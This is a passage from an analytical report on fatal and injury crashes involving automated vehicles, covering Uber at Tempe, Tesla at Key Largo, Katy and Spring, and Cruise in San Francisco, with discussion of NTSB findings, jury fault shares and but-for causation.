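| 3.9 | Vehicle | Moving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object by turns | Stationary or moving along the next lane |
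| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary, not in the car's path |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane; plan to steer round it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane; emergency; one-second delay begins |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Delay ends; alert sounds; plan for a gradual slowdown |

The software predicted an object's path from its past positions and from a typical goal for its type, such as travelling along a lane. Whenever the software classified an object as a different type, it discarded the past positions. It therefore kept losing the evidence that Herzberg was moving steadily across the road. It never classified her as a pedestrian, and Uber had not included crossing the road away from a crosswalk among the goals it could predict.

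Uber had also limited how the system could respond in an emergency. If avoiding a collision needed braking harder than 0.71 g (71 per cent of the acceleration due to gravity), the software delayed braking for one second to prevent violent braking at false alarms. This gave the system time to check that the hazard was real and the operator time to take over, but the system did not alert her when the delay began. After the delay, it would brake hard only if that would avoid the collision completely, not if it would only reduce the force of the impact.

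The delay alone does not explain why the car failed to brake. Based on its recorded speeds, the car was about 73 feet from the point of impact when the software detected the emergency. Stopping in that distance would have required braking at roughly 0.85 g. Police tests indicated that the car could brake at 0.92 g on that road, but Uber limited the system to 0.71 g. Even without the delay, the system would not have braked hard, though its alert could have sounded a second earlier.

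The Volvo also had factory-fitted emergency braking that could detect pedestrians, but Uber's setup switched it off whenever the self-driving system was in control. Both companies thought the two sets of radar might interfere with each other, and Volvo had not designed the brakes to choose between commands from two systems.

A camera inside the car recorded Vasquez looking towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put a phone, for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving on public roads. She looked down again six seconds before the impact and looked up about one second before it. She began to steer away 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph, and braked afterwards.

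### From the police investigation to the plea

Four nights after the crash, Tempe police placed an officer in dark clothes with a bicycle along Herzberg's likely path. A second officer drove the same car towards the first at 5 mph and could see the first officer from 637 feet away. The police also obtained records showing that Vasquez's account had streamed a television show from 9:16 to 9:59 p.m., which covered the whole drive.

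In *Death By Uber 4*, the human-factors specialist Marc Green says the police concluded that the crash was avoidable, but he thinks they measured both visibility and reaction time incorrectly. Their test did make Herzberg's stand-in easier to spot than she would have been, because the officer drove very slowly and knew to look for a pedestrian.

There is also some doubt about what Vasquez was doing, because the streaming records show only that the programme was playing and the camera could not see the phone. She told the NTSB that she had been using the car's tablet, on which operators logged unusual events, but the tablet's data contradicted her. According to Green, she has also said that she was messaging Uber's base on Slack as part of her job.

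The attorney for Maricopa County, which includes Tempe, had a potential conflict of interest, so Yavapai County took the case. In March 2019 the Yavapai office wrote that there was "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation", according to Wamsley's NPR report, *Uber Not Criminally Liable in Death of Woman Hit by Self-Driving Car* (2019). The office did not clear the driver, Vasquez, and recommended that an expert analyse the collision video to establish what the driver "would or should have seen that night".

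Herzberg becomes visible in the video only about two seconds before the impact, but NTSB investigators who visited the road at the same hour could see much better than the footage suggests. Bryant Walker Smith, the law professor who had commented on NHTSA's Autosteer figure, told Wamsley that the prosecutors' decision did not exonerate Uber. The decision also came eight months before the NTSB published its findings about how the company ran its tests.

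In November 2019 the NTSB found that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. It listed three failings by Uber as contributing factors: poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators, and a lack of measures against automation complacency, the tendency to watch a reliable machine less carefully. The other contributing factors were Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and the Arizona transport department's weak oversight of testing.

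A Maricopa County grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide in 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. In Arizona, negligent homicide requires proof that the defendant caused a death, while endangerment requires only that the defendant recklessly exposed someone to a substantial risk of imminent death or injury. Her conviction therefore does not establish that her inattention killed Herzberg, and no jury had to decide whether an attentive operator would have avoided the collision.

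Herzberg's family settled with Uber soon after the crash. Her husband and daughter also sued the city of Tempe, arguing that a brick path across the central reservation looked as if the city had built it for people to cross there. The NTSB described the path but did not list it among the contributing factors.

### Should the operator have come first?

The NTSB had evidence that Vasquez could have prevented the death. The car came out of a curve 3.9 seconds before the impact, with Herzberg in clear view on a lit road. The board calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice her and start braking. That estimate looks cautious, because at the braking rate the police measured, the car needed only about 75 feet to stop, and it was 243 feet from the point of impact when it left the curve.

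But the board also called her long distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency". It cited studies of air traffic control and simulated industrial monitoring, among others, and concluded that people are very poor at watching an automated system for failures. The better the system works, the less likely they are to notice when it fails. Vasquez had completed this route 73 times with the car driving itself. About five months before the crash, Uber had stopped putting a second employee in its test cars, and its supervisors rarely looked at the cabin camera recordings.

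Green accepts almost all of this analysis but calls its conclusion "nothing short of astonishing". He thinks causes should be ranked by who had the most time, knowledge and resources to prevent the death. Uber had months to design a safer test, and Herzberg could have waited for a gap in the traffic, but Vasquez had only a few seconds. He suspects that the board followed an old convention in transport safety and picked the human action closest in time to the crash. He objects that, by that convention, Herzberg's crossing and the software's errors could equally have been chosen.

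The Williston report gives his complaint some support. In that case, the board included the truck driver's failure to yield in the probable cause. Arizona law also required Herzberg to yield, but the board listed her crossing as a contributing factor. The Williston probable cause also attributed the car driver's inattention to overreliance on automation. At Tempe, the probable cause attributed the operator's inattention only to her phone, and the board listed complacency lower down, among Uber's failings.

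Neither list names the software's errors. The board reasoned that an experimental system will make mistakes, so the danger depends on the safeguards around it. It therefore treated the software's failure to recognise a pedestrian as a risk that Uber had not managed. This makes sense for a safety board that wants better testing, but people who read only the probable cause and contributing factors will not learn that the software misclassified Herzberg for more than five seconds.

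Green goes further and claims that looking away from the road made no difference. He argues that many or most ordinary drivers would have hit a person in dark clothes walking in from the side at night, and that an operator dulled by 72 uneventful trips would have done worse. If he is right, Vasquez's distraction was not even a but-for cause. The police test cannot refute him, because its driver was expecting a pedestrian. But the board's estimate leaves a fairly wide margin for a driver who was looking. Green's claim also undermines his own ranking of causes, because if an alert driver would have hit Herzberg anyway, Uber's failure to keep its operators alert, which he calls a major cause, made no difference either.

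The best defence of the board's ranking is that Vasquez did more than let her mind wander. Uber banned phone use in its test cars and explained the ban in training. In the 11 months to February 2018, it caught 18 operators using phones and dismissed nine of them. It required operators to keep their hands near the wheel and a foot near the brake, and trained them to watch for people crossing outside crosswalks. The programme on Vasquez's phone started about three minutes before the car reached the public road, so she did not turn to it out of boredom during that drive. Research on complacency explains why an operator's attention fades, but it does not show that most operators would put on a television show.

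Green answers that Vasquez had learned from earlier trips that looking away was safe. Vice Chairman Bruce Landsberg made much the same point in a separate statement attached to the NTSB report, and he thought Uber had also grown complacent when it removed the second employee. Vasquez also had some reason to expect a warning. Earlier in the same drive, the system had sounded an alert as it handed back control, and she had taken over within three seconds. Before the crash, the alert came far too late for her to do the same.

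The operator's breach of the rules is a good reason to count her conduct as a cause, and a blameworthy one. It is a weaker reason to rank her conduct above Uber's decisions, because the NTSB does not assign blame. The more useful finding for preventing another death is that Uber relied on a rule but seldom checked that anyone followed it. Consistent with this, the board addressed all six of its recommendations to Uber, regulators and an association of state vehicle officials, and none dealt with how operators should behave.

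### A causal model of the crash

In his doctoral thesis, *Accountability for Cyber-Physical Systems*, Kacianka (2022) used the crash to test a way of working out who should answer for an accident. He represented the crash as a causal model of the kind used in Halpern's definition of a cause. In his diagram, one chain leads to the collision from Uber through the driving system, another from Volvo through its emergency brakes, and a third from the operator. Kacianka assumes that Uber's choices disabled the link from Volvo's brakes, so Volvo's chain has no effect on the collision.

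In his model, the operator's place among the causes depends on the car's design. She may be able to take over directly, influence the car only through the machine, or have no influence at all. The facts fit the first possibility, since Vasquez could take control at any moment by steering or braking. She and Uber therefore both remain among the causes, but unlike the NTSB's probable cause, the diagram does not rank them. None of the three chains starts with Herzberg or the state of Arizona, although the board counted both as contributors, so the list of causes reflects what its author chose to include.

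A simulation and a track test suggest that Volvo's automatic braking, which Uber had switched off, could have prevented the crash or made it less severe. Volvo simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's walk across the road with the system on. The car avoided her in 17, often because slowing down gave her time to get clear, and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in that result and assumed that its sensors worked perfectly. It had also designed the pedestrian feature for speeds up to 43 mph, slightly below the car's speed as it approached. But Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, recreated the crash on a closed course with the same model of car and a moving dummy, and the car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it. The but-for case against switching off Volvo's system is therefore at least as strong as the case against Vasquez's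 inattention, and it does not depend on guessing how quickly a person would have reacted.

Other researchers have widened the list of causes further. In *Models and Methods for Collision Analysis*, Stanton, Salmon and colleagues used the crash to compare investigation methods and preferred AcciMap, a diagram that traces decisions at every level from equipment up to government. In *Actor Map and AcciMap*, Stanton and Salmon use AcciMap to shift attention from the driver and pedestrian to wider influences that they call necessary for the collision.

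It is hard to show that something as remote as state policy was necessary for the crash. The nearest evidence comes from Pennsylvania, which published testing guidance afterward. A company that wants a permit there to test above 25 mph must either put a second operator in the car or give a single operator enhanced training. Had Arizona applied the same condition, Uber might have kept its second employee, who might have seen Herzberg or stopped Vasquez from using her phone. But Uber could also have chosen the extra training, and nobody can say whether that would have prevented the crash.

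### What changed

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash, and Arizona's governor suspended its permission to test a week later. The city of Tempe replaced the brick path with rocks and added more signs against crossing.

After internal and external reviews and meetings with NTSB investigators, Uber made most of its changes before the board published its conclusions. It resumed testing in December 2018 on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 mph and with a second employee back in each car. A new camera alerted the driver and a supervisor when the driver looked away for several seconds. Uber had also solved the radar problem, so Volvo's emergency braking stayed on. The new software kept an object's past positions when its label changed, allowed for people crossing anywhere, and no longer delayed emergency braking.

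Uber simulated the crash and reported that its revised software would have started braking more than four seconds before the impact. This supports the view that the old software was a cause. But Uber had changed the software in response to this crash, so the result is weaker evidence of how the new software would handle a different one.

The board recommended that Uber finish building a formal safety management system, which the company expected to take until 2024. In December 2020, Uber agreed to sell its self-driving unit to Aurora, another developer. The board also asked NHTSA to make companies submit safety assessments before testing on public roads. The assessments were then voluntary, and by late 2019 only 16 developers had submitted one, while 62 held permits to test in California alone.

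The board also asked Arizona to require companies to explain in an application how they would deal with inattentive operators, and to have experts review the application before allowing tests. When the board published its report, 20 months after Herzberg's death, Arizona had not changed its rules for cars with an operator inside, so other companies could still test there as Uber had done.

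## Key Largo, 2019, and Katy, 2026: car records and a jury's division of fault

Federal investigators ranked the causes of the deaths at Williston and Tempe but did not say how much each cause had contributed. In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami did assign percentages, holding a Tesla driver 67 per cent responsible for a death at Key Largo, Florida, and Tesla 33 per cent. Tesla must pay about $243 million unless it wins its appeal. Both sides had the car's records, yet they disagreed about which parts of Autopilot were still working when the driver looked away from the road. After a fatal crash in Katy, Texas, in June 2026, the driver and Tesla also gave different accounts of whether he or the software had been in control.

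### The crash on Card Sound Road

On the night of 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving home in his 2019 Model S, with Autopilot on, along a two-lane rural road that ends at a T-junction. Judge Beth Bloom of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida recorded the agreed facts before the trial in the *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025). Autopilot's cruise control held the car to 45 mph away from highways, but McGee was pressing the accelerator and had reached 62 mph. He dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran a stop sign and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck the two people beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, suffered severe injuries.

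McGee accepted that he would have had a clear view of the junction from at least 1,000 feet away, or 11 seconds at his speed. The car's software detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, but sounded no alarm and did not brake. About 1.65 seconds before the impact, Autopilot switched itself off and displayed a message that did not include a reason. As in the Williston crash, the software let the driver use Autosteer on a kind of road that Tesla's manual ruled out.

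### Two accounts of the cause

Benavides's estate and Angulo settled with McGee and went to trial against Tesla. Their experts, Alan Moore and Mary Cummings, agreed that McGee should have been watching the road, but argued that Autopilot's design had made his inattention predictable and that Tesla could have prevented the crash in several ways.

One proposed change was to stop the system from working on roads like this one. Another was to lock out drivers who kept ignoring its warnings. In the three months McGee had owned the car, Autopilot had locked him out 23 times for inattention. He often got it back by pulling over and shifting into Park and then into Drive. It had already locked him out once on the final trip, and one more chime would have locked him out again. Moore proposed a week's suspension after three lockouts. Cummings thought that Tesla's 2023 recall update, which suspends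 repeat offenders, would probably have kept Autopilot off that day. Moore also argued that if the car had braked or sounded a warning when it detected the obstacles, it would have avoided the crash or at least hit the Tahoe more slowly.

Before the trial, Tesla told NPR that the crash "had nothing to do with Tesla's Autopilot technology" (WYSU, 2025). In a motion asking the judge to overturn the verdict, Tesla (2025) argued that McGee was driving badly and was the sole cause of the crash. It said that he knew the stop sign because he drove this route every week and had always braked for it himself. It also said that his foot was overriding the cruise control and that the car detected his hands on the wheel throughout the last 20 seconds.

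The main weakness in the plaintiffs' case was that nobody could know whether McGee would have reached for the phone if Autopilot had been off. Cummings conceded that any answer would be speculative, and Moore conceded that McGee could have crashed without Autopilot. Blocking the system on that road, or locking him out of it, would have prevented the crash only if he had driven more carefully without it. But Tesla overstated the importance of these concessions, because the possibility of a crash without Autopilot did not make one probable. Judge Bloom ruled that the plaintiffs did not have to rule out that possibility to reach a jury.

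McGee's own testimony was the best evidence of what he was thinking, and it was mixed. He testified that he had expected the car to stop for a parked car, but also that he knew Autopilot did not make the car self-driving and would not stop at stop signs. A driver can know a system's limits and still trust it too much, but McGee also had a reason to shift some of the blame.

The braking argument did not depend on McGee's state of mind, but Tesla had designed the emergency brakes to respond to a vehicle ahead in the same lane, and Moore never firmly stated that they should have worked here. Tesla reported that none of the top-rated 2019 cars it tested could have avoided the collision. After Williston, NHTSA had similarly found that Tesla's brakes were no worse than its competitors'. The plaintiffs had a better comparison for the road limits. They said that by 2019 Cadillac's Super Cruise already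 would not operate on roads it was not designed for. Tesla replied that no 2019 car had all the features the experts wanted, but on the plaintiffs' theory, any one of them would have been enough.

### What the car's records left open

According to the car's records, McGee never pressed the accelerator more than 20 per cent of the way down, and both sides accepted that Autopilot stays on at that level. The car kept steering while he controlled the speed. The two sides disagreed about whether pressing the pedal had also disabled Autopilot's braking and the separate emergency brakes. There was no single answer to whether Autopilot was in control, because the car and the driver were each doing part of the driving.

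Cummings could not tell whether Autopilot had held back the emergency brakes or the brakes had failed on their own. The plaintiffs said that the complex algorithms running the systems made the connections between them hard to see. As at Williston, the car's data was of little use without the maker's knowledge of the software.

The dispute affected the crash tests too. Tesla's expert had switched off driver assistance in every test car because, in Tesla's view, McGee had overridden it. The plaintiffs objected that the tests did not recreate the crash. Judge Bloom allowed the tests and left the jury to decide what state McGee's car had been in.

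The two sides also counted the warnings differently. According to the pretrial order, 66 seconds before the impact the car displayed a message that it would not brake while McGee pressed the accelerator, and he then received no alert until Autopilot switched off. In a later motion, Tesla counted one audible warning and four visual ones in the last 75 seconds.

The plaintiffs also accused Tesla of withholding or destroying data in bad faith, and told the jury this showed the company knew it was guilty. According to Tesla, the judge had already rejected the accusation of bad faith, and the plaintiffs' own experts had confirmed that the relevant data survived. During the trial, the judge ruled that the issue had no bearing on punitive damages but let the plaintiffs use it to argue that Tesla was liable. In October 2025 she sanctioned Tesla for "willful" and "deliberate" conduct in the lawsuit,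 Electrek reported. The accusation could have made jurors trust Tesla less, but it was not evidence that the design had caused the crash.

### The verdict and the appeal

The jury put the plaintiffs' losses at $129 million, with $59 million for Benavides's parents, according to the law firm Hanson Bridgett (2025), and $70 million for Angulo. Tesla owed 33 per cent of this, or about $42.6 million. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, which it did not reduce to Tesla's share of the fault.

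On 20 February 2026 Judge Bloom refused to overturn the verdict. She found that the trial evidence "more than supports" it and that Tesla had raised no new arguments, Insurance Journal reported. Tesla then appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida.

Tesla argues that McGee was the only cause of the crash and that no reasonable jury could have found otherwise. In its motion to Judge Bloom, it relied on Florida cases in which a user's misuse of a product was the sole legal cause of the harm, including one about a pilot who was careless in his pre-flight checks. Business groups supported Tesla in July 2026 in the *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026). They argued that the plaintiffs had identified no 2019 car that would have prevented the crash, that Florida law judges a product by the technology of its time, and that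 ordinary buyers would not expect a car to take back control from a driver who was steering and accelerating.

The plaintiffs had answered most of this before the trial. They argued that a manufacturer must guard against carelessness it can foresee, and that McGee's was foreseeable because the NTSB and NHTSA had both found that Autopilot makes drivers complacent. Tesla also had a record of McGee's misuse. Judge Bloom agreed that an injury can have several legal causes and that a driver's admission of fault does not make him the only cause. On buyers' expectations, the plaintiffs blamed Tesla's marketing for making drivers overconfident in the car. McGee had not heard the statements by Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, that they quoted in court, but he thought he had probably watched online videos about the car's features.

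The appeal judges can uphold the verdict without agreeing that Autopilot helped to cause the crash, as long as they find that a reasonable jury could have thought so. Unlike a safety board, which publishes its reasons, the jurors gave percentages of fault without saying whether they blamed the lack of limits on where Autopilot could be used, the weak monitoring of the driver, the brakes or the warnings. Tesla therefore made a fallback argument that there must be a new trial if the evidence fails on any one of the plaintiffs' theories.

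The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026), a web page that tracks the case, listed the appeal as pending in August 2026. The court does not appear to have ruled since.

### What "33 per cent" can mean

If the plaintiffs were right that the crash needed both McGee's distraction and Tesla's weak safeguards, the verdict is not a finding that Autopilot caused a third of the damage, and no measurement of the crash could show that either cause produced 67 per cent of it. Both were but-for causes, because the crash would not have happened if McGee had watched the road or if better safeguards had kept him watching. Removing either one prevents the whole $129 million loss, so each accounts for 100 per cent of the harm and the two shares add up to 200 per cent.

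The 33 per cent figure is also not the probability that the design caused the crash. The plaintiffs had to show that causation was more likely than not, so a jury that put the chance at only one in three would have had to find for Tesla.

Somebody has to choose a rule to get shares that add up to 100 per cent. The economist Lloyd Shapley devised a well-known one for sharing the proceeds of a joint project. It can be applied to harm by adding the causes one at a time, noting how much harm each adds, and averaging over every possible order. If the distraction comes first, it adds nothing, because with good safeguards there is no crash, and the weak safeguards then add the whole $129 million. If the weak safeguards come first, the distraction adds the whole amount. Each cause averages $64.5 million, so the split is 50–50.

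The split depends on which causes are listed. Suppose McGee's speed was also necessary, because at 45 mph he would have looked up in time. Each of the three causes then adds the whole loss if it comes last and nothing otherwise, so each gets a third. McGee's distraction and speed together get 67 per cent and Tesla gets 33 per cent, as the jury decided. But an analyst could also divide Tesla's design into two faults, the lack of limits on which roads Autopilot could be used on and the weak monitoring. If fixing either would have prevented the crash, there are four necessary causes and the split returns to 50–50.

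Doubt about what would have happened also changes the shares. Suppose that the distraction and the design were the only two causes, and that a distracted McGee would have crashed one time in three even with better safeguards. The distraction adds a third of the expected harm when it is counted first and all of it when it is counted second, an average of two-thirds. The design adds nothing when it is counted first and two-thirds when it is counted second, an average of one-third. The shares are again 67 per cent for the distraction and 33 per cent for the design, although there is a two-thirds chance that better safeguards would have prevented the crash.

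| Way of dividing the $129 million | Driver ($ million) | Tesla ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Harm prevented by removing that party's cause, if both are necessary | 129 | 129 |
| Shapley: distraction and design | 64.5 | 64.5 |
| Shapley: distraction, speed and design | 86 | 43 |
| Shapley: distraction, speed and two design faults | 64.5 | 64.5 |
| Shapley: distraction and design, with a one-in-three chance of a crash anyway | 86 | 43 |
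| Jury | 86.4 | 42.6 |

There is no sign that the jurors did any such arithmetic. They had to compare fault, which means judging how the parties behaved. They may have thought that McGee, who sped through a stop sign while feeling for his phone, behaved about twice as badly as a company that let him use Autopilot there. Even that comparison is awkward, because the plaintiffs sued under strict liability, which requires a defective product but no carelessness by its maker. The jurors therefore had to weigh a man's negligence against a flaw in a car.

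Tesla's complaint that McGee's share should be "much closer to 100% than 67%" is therefore hard to test. More data could show that Autopilot made no difference, in which case Tesla's share would be zero. But if Autopilot did make a difference, no further fact about the crash would show whether Tesla's share should be 33 per cent or 10.

People can still read the percentages as a ranking of causes. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a pro-business legal group, told the appeals court that Tesla should pay no punitive damages, partly because the jury had found the driver "primarily responsible". McGee's larger share may be a reason to punish Tesla less, but it does not make the design any less necessary to the crash.

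The effect of the percentages on damages depends on who is suing. The victims at Key Largo were bystanders, so they could collect Tesla's third. If McGee had been the one hurt, the design would have played the same part in the crash. But if a jury had divided the fault in the same way, he would have collected nothing in most states, according to Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla*.

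### Katy: the driver's account and the car's

On the evening of 19 June 2026, a 2025 Tesla Model 3 sped along a residential street in Katy, near Houston, where the limit was 30 mph. The street ended at a junction where drivers had to turn right. The car went straight on, crossed a lawn and broke through the brick wall of a house, killing Martha Avila, 76, who was inside. The driver had minor injuries.

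The driver in the Katy crash told police that the car had been driving itself. He had been using Full Self-Driving (Supervised), Tesla's more advanced software, which can follow a route through city streets but is still a Level 2 system. According to The Next Web's *The driver who crashed a Tesla into a Texas home*, he also told police that he had passed out. Within days, Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, wrote on X that the driver had overridden the software by pressing the accelerator all the way down, and that the car had reached 73 mph (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

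The NTSB published its first findings on 15 July in *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026). It reported that the driver had engaged the software, but that data from the car indicated he had overridden it before the crash by pressing the accelerator to 100 per cent. The car was doing more than 70 mph when it crashed. The driver could therefore have been wrong that the system was driving, even though he had engaged it.

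The NTSB had not determined a cause and labelled its information preliminary, but The Next Web summarised the report as the NTSB saying that the driver, not the software, had caused the crash. The pedal data are strong evidence that the software did not choose that speed, but they do not show why the driver's foot was on the pedal. He may have lost consciousness, mistaken the accelerator for the brake, or meant to speed up. His phone contained searches for "Tesla FSD not aggressive enough", which suggest impatience with the software but do not show what he intended that evening.

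The NTSB also did not report whether the software kept steering after the override, as Autopilot had at Key Largo, or whether the car's emergency brakes could have acted. Even if the software had been off, an investigator trying to prevent another death might ask whether a car should obey a fully pressed accelerator on a short residential street that ends at a house.

### An earlier crash near Houston

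Five years earlier, police had misjudged the driver's role in another crash in the same area. On 17 April 2021, a 2019 Model S hit a tree near Spring, Texas, killing both people inside. Local authorities said that nobody had been in the driver's seat, which suggested that Autopilot had been driving. But Hawkins reported for The Verge that footage from the owner's home security camera showed him getting in on the driver's side. The car had gone only 550 feet before it left the road.

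The NTSB then tried Autopilot in a similar car at the site. Autopilot needs both cruise control and Autosteer, and only cruise control would switch on there (NTSB, 2021). Fire had damaged the crashed car's event data recorder, which stores a few seconds of data around a crash, but the board repaired it with help from the recorder's manufacturer. The data showed that both front seats were occupied, with belts fastened, and that the driver had pressed the accelerator as far as 98.8 per cent, as The Verge (2021) reported that October.

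Investigators of a crash like these first have to establish whether the system was in control, because that determines which causes to investigate. If the software steered towards a tree, they need to examine its cameras and code. If a person floored the accelerator, they need to know about that person's health, intentions and understanding of the car. Police at the scene can rarely tell which happened. At Spring they inferred from what they found after the fire that the driver's seat had been empty, and at Katy they had the account of a driver who faced serious consequences.

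### Who holds the record

The evidence at Spring came from several sources, and an error in one need not have affected the others. The camera belonged to the owner, the NTSB ran its own road test, and the recorder's manufacturer helped recover the data.

The public evidence at Katy is narrower. Security video confirms the car's path, but the finding about the accelerator comes from the car's electronic data. Tesla, a party to the investigation, published its version of those data more than three weeks before the NTSB did. The NTSB did not explain in its preliminary report who had extracted the data or how it had checked them. When a company's account and an official finding come from the same car's data, their agreement would rule out misreporting by the company, but not an error in the data.

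None of this is a reason to think the Katy data are wrong. At Spring, independent evidence supported the same kind of finding, and a false pedal reading would be an odd error for a car that really did reach 70 mph in seconds. But the victims' families cannot easily check the data. At Key Largo, the plaintiffs' experts got access to the car's records only through a lawsuit, and they still could not settle how the braking systems had interacted.

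NHTSA is running its own special investigation of the Katy crash. It was one of 46 such inquiries into Tesla's driver assistance in a decade, according to Condon (2026), *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash*, an Associated Press report. The agency was also examining the software's failure to alert drivers in fog and other poor visibility, an inquiry that could lead to a recall of 3.2 million cars. Such a defect would do little to explain the Katy crash, which happened in daylight and clear weather. Tesla already faced a lawsuit over a woman killed by a car that crashed into a house, according to a headline in Transport Topics that month. The NTSB does not appear to have published a probable cause by early December 2026.

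## San Francisco, 2023, and Santa Monica, 2026: comparing a driverless car with a human driver

At Williston, Tempe and Key Largo, investigators could ask what a particular person would have done if they had been watching the road. A robotaxi has nobody at the wheel, so to apply the but-for test to its driving, an investigator has to invent a driver and choose that driver's speed and reaction time. Those choices can settle the answer. After a Cruise robotaxi hit a pedestrian in San Francisco in 2023, engineers hired by the company concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too. After a Waymo car hit a child in Santa Monica in 2026, Waymo said an attentive human driver would have hit the child at more than twice the speed its car did. The engineers assumed their imagined driver was travelling at the same speed as the robotaxi, and Waymo appears to have done the same.

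### Two injuries in San Francisco

At about 9:29 p.m. on 2 October 2023, an empty Cruise robotaxi and a Nissan with a human driver set off side by side from a traffic light. A woman was crossing the far side of the junction against a "Do Not Walk" signal. The Nissan hit her and threw her in front of the robotaxi, which ran her over, stopped, and then dragged her while trying to pull over. The Nissan's driver fled. The woman survived with severe injuries.

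| Seconds from the robotaxi's impact | Event | Robotaxi's speed (mph) |
|---|---|---|
| 7.9 before | She steps into the crosswalk | 5.5 |
| 5.3 before | She leaves the robotaxi's lane | 13.5 |
| 4.7 before | She stops in the Nissan's lane, blocked by oncoming traffic | 15.0 |
| 2.9 before | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph | 17.6 |
| 0.78 before | She lands in the robotaxi's lane, 21.5 feet from the point of impact | 18.4 |
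| 0.25 before | The software orders braking and steering | 19.1 |
| 0 | The robotaxi hits her | 18.6 |
| 1.78 after | The robotaxi stops | 0 |
| 1.83 after | It moves off and drags her for 20 feet | Up to 7.7 |
| 8.8 after | It stops for good | 0 |

Most of these figures come from Exponent, an engineering consultancy that Cruise hired to find the technical cause. Cruise and its majority owner, General Motors, also hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to examine what Cruise had told regulators. Cruise (2024) filed both reports with a state regulator, with parts of Exponent's blacked out. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who specialises in the safety of self-driving cars, reconstructed the events from the same two reports, without outside funding, in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024). He read the first two speeds in the table, 5.5 and 13.5 mph, from Exponent's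 graphs.

### Could a human driver have avoided her?

Quinn Emanuel wrote that the accident would not have happened but for the Nissan's driver. That is true, but it is also true of the woman's decision to cross, and may be true of the robotaxi's acceleration towards her. San Francisco police cited both the woman and the Nissan's unknown driver, and judged the driver "most at fault".

Exponent likewise attributed the robotaxi's impact to the Nissan throwing the woman into the robotaxi's path. It added one contributing factor, that the robotaxi had not anticipated she might come back into its lane. The software was tracking both the woman and the Nissan, and its predicted paths for them were consistent with a collision, but it checked only whether either would cross the robotaxi's own path.

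To judge whether a human driver would have done better than the robotaxi, Exponent divided a driver's reaction into detecting something, identifying it as a hazard, deciding what to do and starting to do it. It used 2.0 to 3.0 seconds as the typical reaction time for an unexpected hazard at night, and allowed another 1.1 to 1.2 seconds for braking. The robotaxi reached the woman 2.9 seconds after the Nissan did, so Exponent concluded that a reasonable driver would probably not have avoided her.

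Exponent appears to have added the reaction time to the braking time, which overstates how early a driver must start to brake. A braking car takes longer to reach a given point, so it can take longer to stop than it would have taken to get there at full speed. Exponent itself calculated that the robotaxi could have missed the woman if it had ordered braking 0.78 seconds before the impact, although stopping takes more than a second. A person who saw the Nissan hit her and reacted in 2.0 seconds would have braked 0.9 seconds before the impact, just early enough to miss her if they braked as hard as the car could. Anyone who took longer than about 2.1 seconds would still have hit her. Exponent's conclusion therefore holds for most of its hypothetical drivers but not for the quickest.

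The 0.78-second figure also weakens Exponent's statement that the robotaxi might not have avoided the pedestrian even if it had reacted to the Nissan's collision. The robotaxi had about 2.1 seconds to do so, but it did not order braking until half a second after she landed in its lane.

Koopman objects mainly to the robotaxi's earlier acceleration. It more than doubled its speed while the woman was walking across its lane, because its software predicted that she would be gone by the time it arrived. He argues that this was inconsistent with California law, which requires drivers approaching a pedestrian in a crosswalk to take due care and to slow down or do whatever else is necessary for the pedestrian's safety. Before the two reports came out, he had written on his blog, Safe Autonomy (2023), that a prudent human driver would have waited.

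The published speeds support him on the physics. If the robotaxi had held 13.5 mph after she left its lane, it would have been about 40 feet from the point of impact when she landed, instead of 21.5. Even with the same half-second delay, it would have needed less than 25 feet to stop. A person who took a second and a half to react might also have stopped just in time.

Many real drivers would have accelerated as the robotaxi did, and the Nissan's driver did. Exponent's comparison begins at the moment of the Nissan's collision, with an imagined driver already going 17.6 mph, while Koopman's imagined driver has been cautious since the light changed. Koopman also complains that Exponent keeps changing its standard, treating the robotaxi as a machine with good reason to trust its predictions when it accelerates towards a pedestrian, but comparing it with a human who could not have reacted so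 fast when it fails to stop.

### Why the robotaxi dragged her

Comparing the dragging with human driving did not require a fine judgement about reaction times. Exponent said that an alert driver would have known that the car had hit something and would have investigated before driving on. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* reported that Exponent had emphasised that a human driver would have performed better. That is accurate for the dragging, but Exponent had reached nearly the opposite conclusion about the impact.

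Exponent concluded that the root cause of the dragging was that the software mistook a frontal impact for a side impact. After a collision, the software used the other object's last tracked position to determine which part of the car had been hit. The woman was lying too close to the front of the car for the lidar (laser sensors) to detect more than her raised leg, so the software placed her beside the car. After a frontal impact, the car would have made an emergency stop and stayed there. After a side impact, it was supposed to pull over to the outermost lane. It was already in that lane, but the lane's edge was wrongly labelled on its map, so it kept driving to find a place to stop.

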